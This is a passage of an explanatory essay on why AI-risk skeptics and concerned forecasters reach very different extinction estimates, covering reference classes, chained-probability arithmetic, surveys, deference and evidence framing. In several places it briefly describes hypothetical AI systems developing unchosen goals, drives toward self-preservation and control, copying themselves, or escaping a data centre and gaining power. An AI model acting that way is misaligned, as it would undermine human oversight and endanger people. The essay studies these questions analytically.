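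An industrial explosion wouldn't necessarily make AI self-sufficient. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because workers whose tasks were automated could move into the remaining ones. That is a good reply to economists who doubt rapid growth, but the larger economy would still stop without people. AI could therefore control immense industrial power and still be unable to survive human extinction.

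## Why do the two sides stay apart when they share the same evidence?

Two people could agree about everything AI systems and robots had done by late 2026 and still give very different chances of extinction by 2100. A forecast that far ahead also depends on which past events they consider good comparisons, how far they trust a long argument and whose judgement they rely on.

Rosenberg and colleagues report that the skeptics and the concerned group differed on all of these, and they see the disagreements as differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The researchers offer observations rather than a full analysis, and they don't know how much the differences come from professional training, personality, social incentives or something else.

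### Do the two sides want different things?

Judging by what people say in public, the two sides mostly don't share the same evidence. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025, updated September 2026) used language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, breaking each guest's argument about AI into premises and sorting these by type. The paper then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and found that their conclusions conflicted in 82% of 9,182 pairs.

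For each conflict, the models looked for root disagreements, meaning those that don't simply follow from another disagreement.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is desirable | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The guests often discussed current facts but seldom disagreed about them. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks catastrophic risks are overstated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

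Optimists on the podcast tended to describe AI as something people design, so it would lack the drives that animals evolved. Pessimists described AI as developing abilities and goals that nobody chose.

The guests of one podcast aren't a representative sample, and the analysis relied on language models to identify where each pair of arguments diverged. Because people tend to leave their values unstated, the models had to infer 42.5% of the premises about what is desirable, and they may have missed some conflicts. But the 2023 study, in which opponents questioned each other for weeks, also found that values were not the main source of disagreement.

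### Slow change or a smarter species?

Both groups in the 2023 study agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that AI would wipe out a species that had lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was extraordinary to claim that people would keep surviving alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

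The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn humanity's long survival into a forecast. Under this rule, an event that hasn't happened in n periods has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next one. Humanity has survived for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, so the chance of extinction in the next century would be 1/2,002, or about 0.05%, which is close to the skeptics' median of 0.12%.

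But none of those 2,000 centuries included machines that could outthink people, so we can learn very little from the record about what such machines would do. Anyone examining the record would also find that humanity had survived, however dangerous the past had been, because extinction would have left nobody to examine it.

Evidence from robotics and from businesses' use of AI better supports the broader claim that change will be slow, although AI's test scores rose much faster than the superforecasters expected. Slow change would reduce the risk only if people used the extra time to make AI safer.

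The concerned group compared AI to the arrival of humans, which often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, including large mammals on most continents. People hunted these animals or took over their land, and didn't need to hate them to wipe them out. This is a good answer to skeptics who argue that an AI system would have no reason to want everyone dead.

Blake, a skeptic, replied that people kill cockroaches at home, but nobody tries to kill every one. The example shows that a fair comparison must include the many species that survived. One concerned participant had lowered their forecast after reconsidering how often other species died out.

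People also differ from mammoths in ways that should help them. They are building the AI systems, choose how to train them, and can discuss the danger before it becomes overwhelming. But an AI system might learn and multiply far faster than early humans did.

The comparison applies only once AI has a similar advantage over people, and the skeptics' median date for that was 2450. A skeptic could therefore accept the comparison completely and still expect little risk before 2100.

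Someone unsure which comparison is right can give some weight to each. Suppose humanity's survival record implies a 0.05% risk by 2100 and the fate of other species implies 30% (a figure chosen only for illustration).

| Weight on the fate of other species | Combined risk |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 0.35% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 67% | 20% |

On these figures, a person whose estimate ends up near 0.12% has to be more than 99% sure that the comparison with other species is irrelevant. Wesley, a concerned participant, said that conflicting reference classes "should at least cast doubt on extremely confident starting points". That seems right, and it also applies to people who are almost certain of extinction. The skeptics' best defence is that if AI is unlikely to overtake people this century, 30% is far too high for the second comparison.

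### Steps to extinction and steps to survival

Three skeptics said their main disagreement with the other group was that extinction would require a long series of specific events, which is unlikely. Someone would have to build an extremely capable system, it would have to acquire a dangerous goal, people would have to fail to stop it, and so on. The chance of extinction is the product of the chances of all these steps, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have happened.

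Teshi, a concerned participant, called this "default-success" reasoning. The concerned group tended to use "default-failure" reasoning, in which humans survive only if developers find a way to align AI, everyone who builds AI uses that method, and the method keeps working as systems improve. Wesley told Blake that the future could go many ways, and that humans survived in very few of them.

A person can estimate extinction risk by multiplying the probabilities of the steps to extinction, or by multiplying those of the steps to survival and subtracting the result from 100%. Done correctly, both calculations should give the same answer, because humanity either survives or doesn't. But someone who is unsure about every step may give each one a 50% chance. The risk is then 1.6% if they list six steps to extinction and 98.4% if they list six steps to survival. They know equally little in both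 cases, so nearly all of the difference comes from which outcome they divided into steps.

Multiplying probabilities also turns moderate disagreements into large ones. Suppose two people consider the same six steps to extinction, and one gives each step about a 33% chance while the other gives each about 76%. Their totals are about 0.12% and 20%, which match the two groups' final medians. The 170-fold gap between the groups could therefore come from moderate disagreements about each step.

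Gus, a skeptic, put the chance that a superintelligent system would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought some other skeptics would find that high. But Gus forecast only a 0.5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. If a catastrophe requires a system with that aim, the remaining steps must together be about 3% likely. Most of Gus's optimism would then come from doubt about those other steps, such as whether anyone will build a superintelligent system by 2100.

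"P(doom)" is the common shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some published estimates set out their steps. Joseph Carlsmith's has six premises, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses four probabilities. The paper chose its component probabilities to match totals that well-known experts had already given, from 0% for LeCun to almost 100% for Yampolskiy, and calls these components rough guesses. As Grey and Segerie point out, there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), so a list of steps can make a person's existing view look like the result of a calculation.

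### How the choice of steps changes the answer

Dividing a claim into more steps shouldn't change its probability, but it often will if people don't adjust their answers. Suppose someone thinks four steps are each 80% likely, which gives a total of 41%. If a colleague divides the same story into eight or twelve steps and the person still gives each one 80%, the total falls to about 17% or 7%.

| Number of steps | Total if each step gets 80% | Answer per step needed to keep the total at 41% |
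|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 80% |
| 8 | 17% | 89% |
| 12 | 7% | 93% |

Few people can reliably tell an 80% chance from an 89% chance, and many hesitate to say that anything about the future is 93% likely. A critic can therefore make almost any forecast look far-fetched by listing enough steps and multiplying their probabilities. A pessimist can make survival look unlikely in the same way, by listing twelve things that must go right.

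The steps may also share a cause. Suppose there is a 40% chance that alignment is very hard and a 60% chance that it is easier. If it is very hard, each of six steps to extinction is 80% likely, and if it is easier, each is 30% likely. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, so a person who treats the steps as independent puts the chance of extinction at 1.6%. The correct figure is 10.5%, more than six times as high, because the steps tend to happen together.

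Someone who corrects for this has to do it within each step. They should ask how likely people are to lose control of a system that is already extremely capable and has a dangerous goal, rather than of AI in general.

A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. A system that fails to escape its data centre might gain power through the job its developers gave it. If two independent routes each have a 5% chance of leading to that outcome, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%.

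Dividing a forecast into steps is still useful. A vivid story can seem likely because it is easy to picture, even though every added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. Writing down the steps also shows where two people disagree. The combined estimate deserves much less trust than the estimates for individual steps, so a careful forecaster would do the calculation from both directions and investigate if the results differed.

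Long arguments are a weakness of both sides. Across all the AI topics in the podcast study, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. A confident forecast that people will keep control of AI also depends on several things being true.

### What counts as evidence?

The skeptics distrusted untested theoretical arguments. Gus had discussed enough thought experiments at college to be very suspicious of them. Blake thought the concerned group spent too much time theorizing among people who agreed with each other, and mentioned Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Stella, who was in the concerned group, said one of the skeptics' best arguments was that long arguments built on vague ideas such as "intelligence" are often wrong.

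The concerned group considered AI so unlike earlier technologies that past frequencies were of little help, so they relied on reasoning about how it works, though they didn't think such arguments were always right. Wesley argued that the basic case was also fairly simple. People are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want.

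People who rely on theory can go badly wrong without noticing, but those who wait for a demonstration may get one only when it is too late to act. Testing abilities separately is the best compromise available, since an agent can copy itself in a laboratory without endangering anyone. The two sides will still disagree about how well the results apply outside the laboratory.

### Is AI a tool or an agent?

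*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) suggests that opinions about AI risk come in clusters. Field's survey received answers from 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he contacted. People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a misbehaving system. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

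Only 21% of the experts said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew less about such ideas were less worried, so Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the skepticism.

His evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the study. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, so a skeptic could attribute their worry to unfamiliarity too.

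The 2023 study is better evidence on this point. Its eleven skeptics knew the case for concern well by the end, yet their median forecast barely moved. Some AI experts may be unworried because they don't know the arguments, but that doesn't explain why these skeptics remained unconvinced.

### Who changes their mind?

Field also asked participants to read one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the warnings had no clear advantage over the news article. Only 87 people got that far, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect.

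A public event at Harvard in March 2026 produced larger changes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about the case for extinction risk, then Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections. The median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. But the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

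| Knowledge of the subject before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views most, which fits the small changes among the well-informed participants of 2023. But the study had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and one of the study's two authors gave the talk. People may also have felt pressure to agree. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their estimates aren't comparable with ordinary forecasts. The audience also became more confident, but that doesn't show that it became more accurate.

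Committed opponents who work together often change their minds only a little. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that no one's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal Risk Analysis, shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the original report on the 2023 study. It has the same subject and method as that report, and six of its eight authors also worked on the report.

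### Sound deference or group loyalty?

Each side in the 2023 study expected to learn more than the other side did if its own peers changed their minds. For the skeptics, learning whether superforecasters had become worried was worth 1.15% of the most they could learn from any question, compared with 0.43% for the concerned group. The difference was greater for learning whether leading alignment researchers would halve their estimates, which was worth 2.43% to the concerned group and nothing to the median skeptic. Gus explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so a change in their views might not be a reason to change one's own.

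Trusting some people more than others can be rational. Suppose a skeptic starts at 0.1% and believes superforecasters would become worried in half of the futures that lead to catastrophe, but in only 5% of the others. Their worry would be ten times as likely in a future that leads to catastrophe, so if they did become worried, the skeptic should move to about 1%, which was the skeptics' actual median answer. If the skeptic thinks another group would change its mind equally often in both kinds of future, that group's change of mind should not affect the forecast.

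The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people must reach the same conclusion if they start with the same probabilities and each knows what the others now think. This seems to make lasting disagreement irrational, but *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting points is especially doubtful. The assumption clearly fails here, because the two groups began with different ideas of what normally happens.

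Loyalty probably plays a part too. People choose colleagues who reason as they do, read the same material and hear the same rumours, so agreement among ten colleagues is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who formed their opinions independently. Superforecasters and experts have been about equally accurate on the tournament questions answered so far, so neither side's record justifies ignoring the other.

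However, the skeptics' indifference to alignment researchers doesn't prove that they were ignoring them, because the question was about the researchers becoming less worried, and most skeptics' risk estimates had almost no room to fall. A better test would be to ask each side how it would react if opponents it respects moved further away from its view. Someone who follows their own peers in either direction but never responds to the other side is probably being loyal to a group. A person has a better claim to be deferring to good judgement if they can say in advance what track record would earn their trust.

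### Who has to prove their case?

Each side thinks the other's claim is the extraordinary one, so each can demand that the other prove it. These demands can't settle how likely extinction is, because a forecast of 0.1% is as definite as one of 20%, and both need reasons.

A burden of proof makes more sense for decisions than for beliefs. Courts presume that a defendant is innocent because they consider it worse to punish an innocent person than to free a guilty one. Drug regulators expect a company to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. In each case, the rule depends on which mistake would do more harm. Someone could therefore think extinction very unlikely and still want AI companies to prove that their systems are safe, while someone more worried could think that heavy restrictions would do more harm than good.

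### What a single probability hides

The two groups might also have meant different things by their numbers. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. In his example, someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, depending on the unseen sides, but a person who judges by the visible sides would say it is one in three.

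Lohn proposes that experts also rate the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, which he calls "belief", and the strength of the evidence against it. Whatever remains is ignorance. "Plausibility" is belief plus ignorance. To get a probability, he divides belief by the total evidence for and against, leaving out ignorance.

He then shows that the two groups from 2023 could have had the same amount of evidence for a catastrophe. The last column below shows the result of a different calculation, which splits the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe.

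| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability, Lohn's method | Probability, ignorance split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 50% |

In this example, the groups disagree only about how much evidence there is that things will go well and how much is unknown. This is only a possibility, because the researchers didn't ask participants for these amounts. Participants' comments suggest that the groups did differ on the evidence for a catastrophe, since the concerned group gave much more weight to the fate of other species.

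The last two columns show a serious problem with the method. Changing only how it treats ignorance shrinks a 250-fold gap to a twofold one. Lohn acknowledges that different rules for combining experts' answers can also give very different results. His numbers are also as subjective as the probabilities they would supplement.

Single probabilities are still useful. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the 2023 study, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that decision-makers rely on forecasts anyway, usually without stating them. Stating a forecast at least lets others question it. Lohn also recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, alongside his two extra questions. If the researchers had asked those questions in 2023, they might have learned whether the skeptics' 0.12% came from strong evidence that people will be safe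 or from a lack of evidence that they won't be.
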